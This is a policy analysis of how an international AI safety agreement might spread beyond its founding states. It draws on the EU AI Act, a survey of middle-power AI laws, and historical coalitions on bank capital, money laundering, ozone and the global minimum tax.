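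They describe a company as deciding first whether to stay in Europe and then whether to sell the European version elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns 900 million euros a year in Europe and 2.1 billion in the rest of the world. A new EU rule requires a safeguard that makes its model refuse some requests, and the developer loses 2 percent of its revenue wherever the safeguard applies. It will stay in Europe, where it loses only 18 million. Applying the safeguard everywhere would cost another 42 million. If the safeguard is a filter that the developer can switch off outside Europe for 10 million, it will offer two versions. If the safeguard has to be trained into the model, and a second model would cost 200 million, the developer will sell the European version everywhere.

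Now suppose the rule limits what the model can do, and costs 30 percent of revenue instead of 2 percent. Selling the limited model outside Europe would lose the developer 630 million, so it would pay the 200 million for a second, stronger model to sell there. The developer would therefore follow the severe rule only in Europe, even though it would follow the mild one worldwide.

Governments have several reasons to copy an EU rule. They may expect it to work well, or encounter it in international standards that the EU helped to write. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rule at home, so that their local competitors have to bear the cost too. The EU can also attach conditions to trade, but that is conditional market access, so the rule would hardly be spreading unaided. Lobbying by companies would suit the founders best, since foreign businesses would do the persuading for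 them. However, Siegmann and Anderljung found that this had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management and audits.

A copied law may also change little in practice. More than a dozen countries adopted versions of the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, which had led to little litigation even in Europe.

### Bradford's five conditions, applied to AI

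In a later interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), Bradford lists what a jurisdiction needs to regulate the world on its own. It must have a large consumer market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also target something that can't easily move away, and it must be impractical for companies to follow different rules in different places.

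The European market is probably large enough for its rules to spread without a treaty. The EU is the world's largest importer of digital services, according to CER's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets*, and a few multinational companies supply most of the advanced AI. But European law does not constrain a developer without European customers, such as a Chinese company that sells only in China or a government laboratory that sells nothing.

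The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. It has long experience of regulating products, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that the EU's AI Office has too few resources for its mandate, and that companies may end up leading implementation of its code of practice. The EU also has no official technical standard yet for general-purpose models.

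Strictness matters because a company that already follows a tougher rule elsewhere doesn't have to change anything to comply. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the United States not to pass stricter legislation than the EU, and at the federal level it has not. The EU has become less committed to strict rules since their forecast, as it showed by postponing part of the AI Act in 2026.

Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they are, with capital, which leaves when regulation becomes a burden. A hospital in Lyon won't move abroad to buy a different AI model, but a developer can train one wherever it finds enough chips and electricity. A law that covered only training inside the EU would mostly drive training out. The AI Act avoids this by covering models sold in Europe wherever their developers trained them.

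The main disagreement, which Schwab and colleagues summarise, is over whether companies can follow a market's rules only in that market. Christoph (2026) argues that they can with AI, because the model can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork around it changes, so European customers get full risk assessments and others get the bare minimum. Christoph contrasts this with data protection law, which made companies rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, after which a weaker parallel system saved them nothing. Iradukunda (2025) disagrees, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's code for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much.

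They disagree less than it seems, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the law eventually requires changes to the model itself. Both positions are consistent with the example, in which the developer extended the trained-in safeguard to other markets but switched off the filter there. A developer could also run a dangerous-capability test once, since the result holds for every copy of the model, and still show the report only to European regulators.

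Even data protection rules are easier to confine to one region than their reputation suggests. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026) compared 525 popular websites as they appeared to visitors in different countries. About 28 percent showed cookie banners everywhere, while many others showed them mainly in the EU. Visits from Germany and Spain produced about half as many connections to tracking companies as visits from outside the EU. European law clearly changed what these sites did, but many limited the change to Europe, since a website can easily detect where a visitor is.

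There is little direct evidence yet of companies applying the AI Act abroad. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the French company Mistral was the only provider to refer to the Act explicitly, although providers generally used the vocabulary of European data protection law. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because companies are unlikely to describe safety measures in a privacy policy, and in 2025 the AI Office could not yet enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

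### What the delays changed

Most of the 2022 forecast concerned "high-risk" systems, a category in the AI Act that includes systems used in medical devices and hiring. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that these systems would make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought companies were likely to apply the rules abroad for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal technology, but less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

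Nobody can check this yet, because the rules have not taken effect. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Council gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만* (송, 2026), gives these dates and an estimate that compliance will cost 29,300 euros a year per system.

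Besides loosening the law, the amendments simplified the duties of smaller organisations and extended the restrictions on harmful uses, including sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU mainly gained time. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry complained the EU was deregulating too slowly, while digital-rights groups complained it was going too far.

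The delay still matters abroad. Governments that want to see whether Europe's high-risk rules work before copying them will now learn nothing before 2028. Companies also have less reason to redesign products early if they think Europe might postpone the deadline again.

For frontier models, however, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 as planned. But the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid in the EU, so the detailed safety measures that Iradukunda expects to become a global baseline bind only the companies that sign the code. Foreign companies would probably learn more about the Act's reach from a first large fine, or a decision not to impose one, than they have from these amendments.

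### What twenty other governments have done

Schwab and colleagues give the best available picture of the second route. They examined the EU and nineteen states, including Britain, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. They call these "AI middle-powers" because none hosts a frontier developer, so each has to govern models built mostly in the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official texts for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing, prohibitions and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search found nothing.

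The study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 85, or 22 percent, were binding. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while about half of the jurisdictions had none of their own. Six of the 136 provisions on testing were binding.

| Response | Where | What it amounts to |
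|---|---|---|
| Own binding law on developers | South Korea | Risk duties, with a compute threshold ten times the EU's |
| Comprehensive bills | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria | Strict duties on developers, none yet enacted |
| Mainly voluntary guidance | Japan, Singapore, India | Testing methods, procurement conditions and advice |
| Public testing without a general AI law | Britain, Canada | State institutes that can test models but cannot order changes |
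| Reliance on the EU | Switzerland | A single relevant national text; experts credit the AI Act's reach |

South Korea has followed the EU most closely, but its rules still differ. Its threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP instead of the EU's 10²⁵, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. California uses the same threshold as South Korea, so it isn't clear which law influenced South Korea's.

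Chile is an example of how a close copy of the AI Act can fail. Its government proposed one, but academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. The EU's delays may have made the bill harder to defend, but they can't explain its early troubles, because it dates from 2024, before the delays.

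Where governments outside Korea borrowed one of the Act's categories, they took the one for high-risk uses, which the EU has postponed. A frontier standard would need the Act's category of general-purpose models, but that category has barely spread, and no government in the sample adopted it by name.

These results are weak evidence about why a government wrote a particular rule. Two countries can pass similar laws because one copied the other or because both faced the same problem. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than its followers. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the shares may not hold for other countries. They left out companies' behaviour, so their results don't cover the first route at all. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so counting binding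 rules can understate a government's influence.

Some critics would not mind if the AI Act spread slowly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports worries that European rules fit poorly with the economies and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that people outside Europe live under rules they had no part in making. An agreement that gave new members a vote would partly address this objection.

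### When does copying pay?

In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) asked why outsiders would copy one rule and resist another from the same regulator. The study covers finance in the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States, with Britain some way behind, dominated world markets. Simmons takes the dominant regulator's rule as given, since its market is too large for foreign competition to force the regulator to back down. The outcome then depends on whether outsiders gain by copying the rule, and on whether the dominant centre suffers if they don't.

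| Financial rule | Did copying pay? | Did lax rules abroad harm the dominant centre? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes | Yes | Spread mostly through market pressure |
| Accounts of listed companies | Yes | Very little | Companies switched by themselves |
| Money laundering | No | Yes | Slow and partial spread under political pressure |
| Sharing information on fraud | No | Somewhat | Agreements between pairs of regulators |

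Accounting was the easiest case. Foreign companies that wanted to sell shares in New York had to follow American accounting rules. Under those rules, Daimler-Benz's 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Many European companies still adopted the American rules or similar international ones because they wanted access to American investors. The US regulator did not press anyone to adopt them because it had little reason to.

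Each country that tightened its money-laundering rules made secrecy more valuable in those that had not. Bankers in Liechtenstein described even a mild duty to report suspicious activity as a direct threat to the country's competitiveness. Congress gave the president power to shut uncooperative foreign banks out of the American payments system, but this had little effect, partly because officials feared retaliation and the growth of rival systems. The United States and its allies then turned to an international body that could put pressure on many countries at once.

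#### Reporting incidents

As in the accounting case, a duty to report AI incidents adds little cost, because a company that has already written a report for Brussels can send it to another regulator for almost nothing. But no investor or customer demands that a country collect such reports, so its government gains little by copying the duty. The mapping supports this. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and only EU law places a binding one on the companies that provide the models.

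Simmons's case of securities fraud is a closer match. Regulators needed information that only their foreign counterparts had, and those counterparts worried about confidentiality. The two sides solved this with bilateral agreements, and American regulators had more than ninety by the end of 1997. Each agreement created a small club good, because only the two parties could use the information. Simmons concedes that this case fits the theory least well, since the theory predicted little harmonisation.

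Bilateral agreements may not be enough for AI. When Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995, the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka each held part of the information about its dangerous position, but no regulator had seen the whole. The following year, 49 exchanges and clearing houses signed a wider agreement. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap in AI. None of the twenty jurisdictions they studied has a body responsible for combining reports from different developers. If the same fault appeared in three companies' models in three countries, each regulator might see only an isolated incident.

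#### Limits on training

A limit on training, such as a ban on models above a certain capability until developers can control them, resembles rules against money laundering. Suppose the founders adopt such a limit and Norland, the hypothetical country with a single ambitious developer, does not. Norland's data centre becomes more valuable because it can rent chips to companies that can no longer train these models at home. The founders are still exposed to whatever those companies build. Norland therefore gains by not adopting the limit, and the founders have strong reason to pressure it to adopt one.

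Large training runs are easier to locate than dirty money, which can pass through a bank in any small jurisdiction. Only a few places have enough advanced chips for these runs, so the founding states could concentrate on those places, at least while frontier training still needs so many chips.

AI also has no regulator as dominant as the American one was in finance, because the EU has the law while the United States has most of the chips. If the United States resists a limit, the EU can't press it the way the United States once pressed Liechtenstein.

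### What would spread unaided?

Requirements to test a model before release and protect its weights from theft have the best chance of spreading through companies. A developer that does either for its European customers has done it for everyone who uses the same model. The founders would need to enforce these requirements seriously in their own markets, but customers in Norway or Kenya would benefit even if their own governments passed no law. Companies can more easily restrict labels, disclosures and filters to one market, so these will probably spread less.

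Other governments would need a modest inducement to join an incident-reporting system. The founding states could give them access to the pooled reports in return for contributing their own, under a common format and confidentiality rules. A small state would learn far more from the pool than from its own few incidents, so it would have a reason to join that does not depend on access to chips or on threats.

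Limits on training and duties that cover projects a company never intends to sell in Europe both need much stronger inducements. Setting up a competent national regulator does too, because it takes more than copying a law.

The spread of rules without a treaty both helps and hinders a wider agreement. It makes joining easier for a state whose companies already follow the founders' rules in order to export. But such a state may also decide, as Switzerland seems to have done, that the EU's law protects it well enough without one of its own. Its exporters would still follow the EU's rules, but a developer that sold only at home would remain unregulated.

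## Did earlier coalitions of this kind succeed?

Some rules, such as limits on AI training, do not spread without pressure. Small groups of governments have applied such pressure before, over bank capital, money laundering, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and corporate tax. All four standards spread far beyond their founders, but they changed the behavior of banks, factories and companies much more in some cases than in others.

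### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, who take the first losses when loans go bad. Banks with more capital are less likely to fail, but they can lend less for every dollar their owners put in. A government that demands more capital than other governments do therefore makes its banks safer but less competitive. AI companies likewise complain that strict national safety rules make them less competitive.

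In the early 1980s, the nine largest American commercial banks had lent 140 percent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then became unable to repay. According to *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* (Oatley), Congress wanted banks to hold more capital in response, but the banks argued that this would shift business to foreign competitors, particularly Japanese ones. Congress then linked higher requirements at home to an international agreement.

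*How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) reports that Paul Volcker, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, proposed a 5 percent minimum for bank capital to other central bank governors in 1984, and that they rejected it. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve rich countries, kept studying the question but struggled with the many national definitions of capital. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England then negotiated with each other instead, and announced a joint proposal in January 1987 after about three months. Japan agreed to the main terms in September, the whole committee followed in December, and the governors adopted the Basel Accord in July 1988.

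The two founders controlled access to New York and London. Japanese banks did over 35 percent of London's international banking business, according to the Bank of England's *Japanese banks in London*. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, found that these banks disliked the proposal but feared that if Japan refused it, they would lose access to both markets, which would have been a disaster for their foreign operations.

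The founders never had to carry out that threat, which was weaker than it looked. The American agencies put off adopting the rules even for their own banks until more countries had agreed (Lichtenstein 1988, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*). If Japan had refused, the American rules might never have taken effect.

Japan also had bargaining power because its banks made more than a third of the world's international loans. An agreement without them would have left American banks with the disadvantage they were complaining about. Japan used this power to change the definition of capital. Its banks had large shareholdings that had risen far above their purchase price, and they wanted to count 70 percent of these unrealised gains as capital. The three governments settled on 45 percent.

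Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the Accord offered no joint gains. They say the United States wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and won agreement only by using its market power to remove the status quo as an option, much as Gruber's theory of go-it-alone power would predict. Tamura disagrees, arguing that Japan's finance ministry had wanted stricter capital rules since the early 1980s and used the foreign pressure to overcome domestic opposition. In 1988 both the ministry and the banks considered the result a success. Quillin adds that investors at the time saw it as a victory for Japanese banks.

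These accounts can be reconciled, since the Americans may have wanted to weaken Japanese banks and still agreed to terms that suited those banks. The ministry's position is the most useful detail for an AI agreement, because a regulator in a reluctant state may likewise privately welcome outside pressure and help the founders apply it.

#### How the founders reached 8 percent

The Accord set the minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted loans. A loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage counted half, and a loan to the government of a rich country did not count at all. A bank with $100 billion in company loans and $50 billion in mortgages had $125 billion in risk-weighted loans and needed $10 billion in capital.

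The committee's chair, Peter Cooke, said they had set the 8 percent "by the seat of the pants". Nobody had derived it from a theory of how banks fail. Amrein reports that 10 percent was suggested in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987, and that most banks already held between 7 and 10 percent. The members also stretched the definition of capital to suit one another. American and British banks could count certain kinds of debt, Swiss banks hidden reserves, and Japanese banks their unrealised gains. The founders of an AI agreement could easily do the same by agreeing on a strict-sounding test and letting each country decide what passes it.

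The Accord then spread with little political pressure. Simmons cites a survey of 129 countries in 1994, in which all had some capital requirement and 92 percent reportedly used a method like Basel's. Banks from countries without such rules risked looking less sound to their partners abroad, so their governments had a reason to adopt the rules. AI certification might spread the same way if customers came to see it as a sign of a safer product.

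#### What the ratios concealed

Large banks in the founding countries held more capital, and by the end of 1993 their capital ratios exceeded the minimum, often by a wide margin. But a higher ratio did not always mean a safer bank, and Japan was the clearest example.

Suppose a Japanese bank has 1,000 billion yen in risk-weighted loans, so it needs 80 billion in capital to meet the 8 percent minimum. Its owners have put in 50 billion. It also holds shares that it bought for 30 billion, now worth 100 billion. It can count 45 percent of the 70 billion gain, or 31.5 billion, which brings its capital to 81.5 billion, just above the minimum. Then share prices halve. The gain shrinks to 20 billion, of which 9 billion counts, and the bank's ratio drops to 5.9 percent. To get back to 8 percent without new capital, it would have to cut its lending by more than a quarter.

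Tokyo share prices fell by about half after 1989, and several banks later struggled to meet the minimum capital ratio. In 1998 the government changed the accounting rules so that banks could value shares at their purchase price, even if they were now worth less. Tamura reports that 16 of the 19 largest banks switched to this method. The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan had one of the highest capital ratios among them under the new rules, but it failed that October.

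American banks found other ways around the Accord. Its rules gave a loan to a heavily indebted start-up the same weight as one to the safest corporation, so banks had a reason to make the riskier loan and charge more interest. Banks could also package their best loans as securities and move them off their balance sheets, leaving the weaker loans behind. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used this way amounted to more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest American banks. AI developers could find similar ways around a compute threshold.

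The committee revised the Accord in 2004 and again after the 2008 financial crisis, but these versions spread less well. MFW4A, a partnership on African finance, cites a 2015 survey in which 90 of 100 jurisdictions outside the committee had adopted or were adopting at least part of the 2004 version, Basel II. But Jones and Zeitz found that adoption of both revisions was typically shallow and highly selective.

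Even the United States fell behind. Its regulators proposed capital rules far stricter than the committee had recommended, and the process stalled. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), the regulators had no plans in December 2024 to finish the rules before the change of president.

### Money laundering

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal profits as lawful income. Few governments wanted to copy American rules against it, because bank secrecy attracted deposits. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to change this. In 1990 the FATF issued forty recommendations to states, including making it a crime to launder drug profits, banning anonymous accounts and allowing the seizure of criminal assets. It later added rules against financing terrorism.

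The FATF started with its own members, who review one another's laws. For several years Turkey was the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, and Simmons reports that it changed its laws significantly after the FATF sanctioned it. The FATF also pressured non-members. In 1996 it publicly attacked a Seychelles law that promised immunity from prosecution to anyone who invested more than $10 million in approved schemes. A few years later it published a list of countries with seriously inadequate laws, including Russia, Israel, Panama and Liechtenstein. It now keeps a blacklist for the worst cases and a grey list for countries with less serious failings.

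Countries on the grey list face no formal restrictions. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) attributes the pressure on them to banks and investors, which treat the list as information about risk and may restrict a listed country's access to capital. This gives its government a reason to change the law. If this account is right, the founders relied on private companies for most of the enforcement.

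There is good evidence that listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund paper, estimated that these inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after listing. Countries often have other problems when the FATF lists them, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the listing itself causes. Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared countries just on either side of the cutoff for listing and still found a drop in inflows of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

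It is less certain that governments reform because of the lost capital. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a self-described work in progress, reports results that cast doubt on this market explanation. A government might also change its laws out of embarrassment, or because the United States asked it to.

For an AI coalition, publishing a list of uncertified states might be enough if market pressure makes states comply, and the founders might not need a ban on trade. But if compliance depends on diplomatic pressure from Washington, the same list could have little effect without American support.

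Verastegui Lira also found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows after they came off the list. Banks that have cut ties with a country do not all return once its laws improve. This suggests that the threat of listing gives governments a stronger reason to reform than listing itself, because a government that reforms before it is listed avoids the whole loss, while one that reforms afterward recovers only part of it.

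The lists have also harmed people who do not launder money. When foreign banks pull out of a country to avoid risk, honest exporters there can lose the credit that finances their shipments. Al-Jarani's *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* criticises the burden the rules place on poorer states, most of which did not help write them. An AI certification scheme could cause similar harm if cautious chip sellers and cloud companies avoided every customer in a country with a doubtful certificate.

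Nobody knows whether criminals launder less money than they would have without the FATF. Around 2000 the head of the International Monetary Fund put the amount at 2 to 5 percent of world output, a range so wide that even a large improvement could go unnoticed. It is easier to measure whether countries have adopted the rules. The FATF's own review in 2022 concluded that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many still did not apply them effectively. An AI agreement could easily produce the same result, with widely adopted laws and little evidence of their effect, because certifiers can check a licensing law much more easily than they can judge whether it has made an accident less likely.

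### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries ten extra years. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined.

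The treaty also barred members from buying CFCs from non-parties and, later, from selling CFCs to them. Members had three years to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and those that accepted the list then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. A country that stayed out could keep making CFC refrigerators, but it would lose most of its foreign customers.

Brack, who studied these rules, describes an exception that resembles jurisdictional certification. A country outside the treaty faced no trade restrictions if it submitted data and the members found that it met the limits. The treaty thus penalised outsiders for their emissions, not for refusing to sign. An AI agreement with the same exception would be easier to defend under trade law, and a government could comply without joining an organisation led by its rivals.

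#### Trade limits, money or substitutes?

People who study the Montreal Protocol disagree about why it succeeded, and Brack found that even its negotiators disagreed about what the trade rules were for. Some thought the main purpose was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others thought it was to stop CFC factories from moving to countries without limits, and saw wider membership as a side effect.

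Aid also helped. In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, which Gallagher describes as a way to encourage broad and effective participation. China and India, which had stayed out until then, both joined within about two years. This fits Bernauer and colleagues' finding that environmental treaties offering assistance attract many more ratifications. But the fund had its own free-rider problem, because some members did not pay their share. Duval asks whether that breaks the treaty, and what developing countries could do to force payment.

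The third explanation is that giving up CFCs was cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and chemical companies could earn money by selling the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the same year that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the agency's figures, the benefits of US cuts would have been many times their cost even if no other country had made cuts.

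These explanations probably account for different parts of the result. The substitutes and the size of the health benefits explain why the founders wanted deep cuts and could keep tightening them. The fund best explains why China and India joined when they did. The trade rules mattered most for countries that exported refrigerators or electronics and were not very concerned about ozone. But it is impossible to measure how much each contributed, because all three arrived within a few years of each other and every country eventually joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison.

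Behaviour clearly changed in this case. The world has phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty covers, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Violations still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned substance, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions later fell again. The environmental campaign group EIA (2025) notes that the reviews that followed the discovery found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

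AI does not yet have anything like the substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold, so customers lost almost nothing when CFCs disappeared. Some safety duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, may also take little away from customers, but a limit on capability takes away what they pay for.

### The global minimum tax

Large companies can often move profits on paper to a country that hardly taxes them, which pushes other countries to lower their own rates. In 2021 the G7 finance ministers agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of at least 15 percent. Within months, more than 130 governments had accepted a 15 percent minimum in talks led by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The rules apply to companies with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros.

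If such a company pays less than 15 percent in some country, another tax makes up the difference:

top-up tax = (15% − the rate actually paid) × profit in that country

Suppose a German company earns 100 million euros in Norland, the hypothetical country from earlier sections, and pays 5 million in tax there. The top-up is 10 million, ignoring the allowance for staff and buildings that the real calculation subtracts first. Norland can collect the 10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, Germany can, because the parent company is based there. If Germany had stayed out of the scheme, other countries where the company operates could divide the 10 million among themselves.

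The founders designed the rule for dividing the top-up tax to deal with states that refused to take part. If a government stayed out, its companies would still pay 15 percent, but the money would go to other governments. As with Nordhaus's climate tariff, members earn money by enforcing the rule.

It makes sense for a tax haven to collect the money itself. *The Financial Times* reported that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) asks whether these windfalls mean the scheme works as intended or that countries will now compete in other ways, including with tax incentives. For example, Norland could collect the extra 10 million and return most of it to the company as a research subsidy. Its law would meet the standard, and the company would be almost as well off as before.

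#### The American exemption

The Biden administration had supported the agreement, but Congress never adopted it. In January 2025 President Trump withdrew American support and declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. American companies still faced top-up taxes abroad, so Congress considered a "revenge tax" aimed at countries that imposed them. It dropped the idea in June 2025, and the G7 announced that it would exempt American companies. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) describes the resulting guidance, which the OECD published on 5 January 2026.

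The package exempts groups with an American parent company from the top-up taxes that other countries could charge on profits earned outside their own borders. The official reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but RSM reports that 147 members agreed to the package and that only the United States qualified when it came out. The exemption covers financial years from 2026, and the members will review it by 2029.

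American companies are not fully exempt. Grant Thornton notes that the full rules still apply to them for 2024 and 2025, and that they must keep paying domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them. The EU has confirmed that the package applies under its own rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026).

Suppose the company with profits in Norland is American. Before 2026, it would have owed the extra 10 million to some government, whatever Norland did. Now only Norland can charge it under the scheme. If Norland does not, the company keeps the money, apart from anything the United States collects. Norland again has a reason to use low taxes to attract American companies, which is what the agreement was supposed to prevent.

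It is too early to say how much companies have changed. The first detailed tax disclosures under new American accounting rules show major companies still using tax havens, according to *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026) by the FACT Coalition, which campaigned for the disclosures. However, these disclosures cover the period before the exemption began, so they cannot show its effect.

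The minimum tax is the closest parallel to what might happen if the United States left an AI agreement. A small state that refuses the tax has no good response. But the United States could threaten to tax its partners' companies and investors in return, and within months the founders gave in by treating American law as equivalent to the standard. An AI coalition under similar pressure could decide that the voluntary White House Accord was equivalent to its own binding rules. It would then keep its largest member in name but exempt most of the leading developers.

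The founders can also take some encouragement from this case, because the agreement did not collapse when the largest economy withdrew. Other members kept their laws, and domestic top-up taxes kept raising money. One reason for members to stay was that each benefits from its own top-up tax even if others leave. An AI agreement held together mainly by access to American chips would not have this protection.

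### What the successes had in common

| | Bank capital | Money laundering | Ozone | Minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founders** | United States and Britain, 1987 | G7, 1989 | About two dozen governments, 1987 | G7, then more than 130 governments, 2021 |
| **Minimum standard** | Capital of 8 percent of risk-weighted loans | Laws against laundering, no anonymous accounts | Halve CFC use, later phase it out | 15 percent tax on large companies' profits |
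| **What outsiders stood to lose** | Access to New York and London; reputation | Foreign capital and banking ties | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Tax revenue, which other states collect |
| **Spread** | Over 100 countries | Most countries, slowly | Every UN member | Wide, but American groups are exempt from key parts |
| **Laws or behaviour?** | Both, but the ratios often flattered the banks | Mostly laws; effect on crime unknown | Both | Laws and some revenue; too early for the rest |

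In each case, the founders could withhold something without hurting themselves much. Banks avoid listed countries to protect themselves, and tax authorities collect extra money. Governments that banned imported CFC refrigerators protected their own manufacturers. The founders would lose more by refusing to sell chips. A ban on uncertified AI products is closer to the earlier cases, at least in countries whose own developers would gain the customers.

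Standards also spread most easily where complying required little change or was profitable. Many banks already held close to 8 percent capital when the Basel Committee chose that minimum, and CFC producers had replacements to sell. Countries that gained from secrecy resisted money laundering rules for much longer. Testing and security duties for AI are closer to the banking and CFC rules, while limits on training are closer to the money laundering rules.

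Three of the coalitions also made concessions to powerful states that might otherwise have stayed out, and these tended to weaken the standard where it mattered most. One let Japanese banks count the gains that later vanished. Developing countries got extra time to use CFCs just as their demand was growing. The American exemption covers many of the world's largest multinationals. The ozone treaty recovered because its members could tighten the limits later and pay for compliance, and because a ten-year delay did not ruin the result. In AI, the states with frontier developers have the most bargaining power, so a similar concession would cover the most dangerous models, and a ten-year delay could do far more harm.

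Ozone is also the only one of the four cases in which behaviour clearly changed as the founders intended. Its goal was measurable because scientists can detect CFCs in the air regardless of what governments report. A bank's capital ratio depends on accounting rules that its own government can rewrite, and nobody can observe laundered money directly. The founders of an AI agreement would therefore learn more from counting tests, thefts and incidents than from counting states that have passed a law.

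These four cases are well known largely because they spread, so they make the strategy look more reliable than it is. Volcker's 1984 proposal had the same purpose as the Basel Accord and went to many of the same central banks, but few people remember it. Between 1995 and 1998, OECD members tried to write a treaty on foreign investment that other countries could join later. The talks collapsed after France withdrew, so no outsider had to decide whether to join. Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that most treaties fail to produce their intended effects, which is a better guide to the odds. The exceptions were treaties that govern trade or finance, which is not the main purpose of an AI safety agreement. The Basel and FATF cases suggest that even in finance, an agreement can change laws much more than behaviour.

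## What can a coalition withhold from outsiders, and for how long?

The founders of an AI agreement could withhold four main benefits from outsiders: advanced chips and the machines that make them, cloud computing, the strongest models, and the right to sell AI products in members' markets. A few governments control most of the supply of each. But outsiders can sometimes smuggle, rent or copy what they can't buy, and a rival may offer them a substitute.

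### The nuclear and missile suppliers

For about fifty years, governments have coordinated refusals to sell sensitive technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with technology that other countries had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. Their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members, according to its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Since 1992, members have agreed to sell reactors, fuel and related equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if those states accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. Belfield's plan for chips borrows this condition.

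In 1987, the G7 countries founded a similar group for missile technology, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which has 35 members. Both groups have a "no undercut" rule. If Germany refuses to sell a machine tool to a buyer it suspects of making missiles, and notifies the other members, Italy has to consult Germany before approving the same sale by an Italian company. The US export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule this way in its *Missile Technology FAQs*. Italy can then still approve the sale, so the rule is weaker than its name suggests. An AI agreement that automatically cut off uncertified states would be much stricter.

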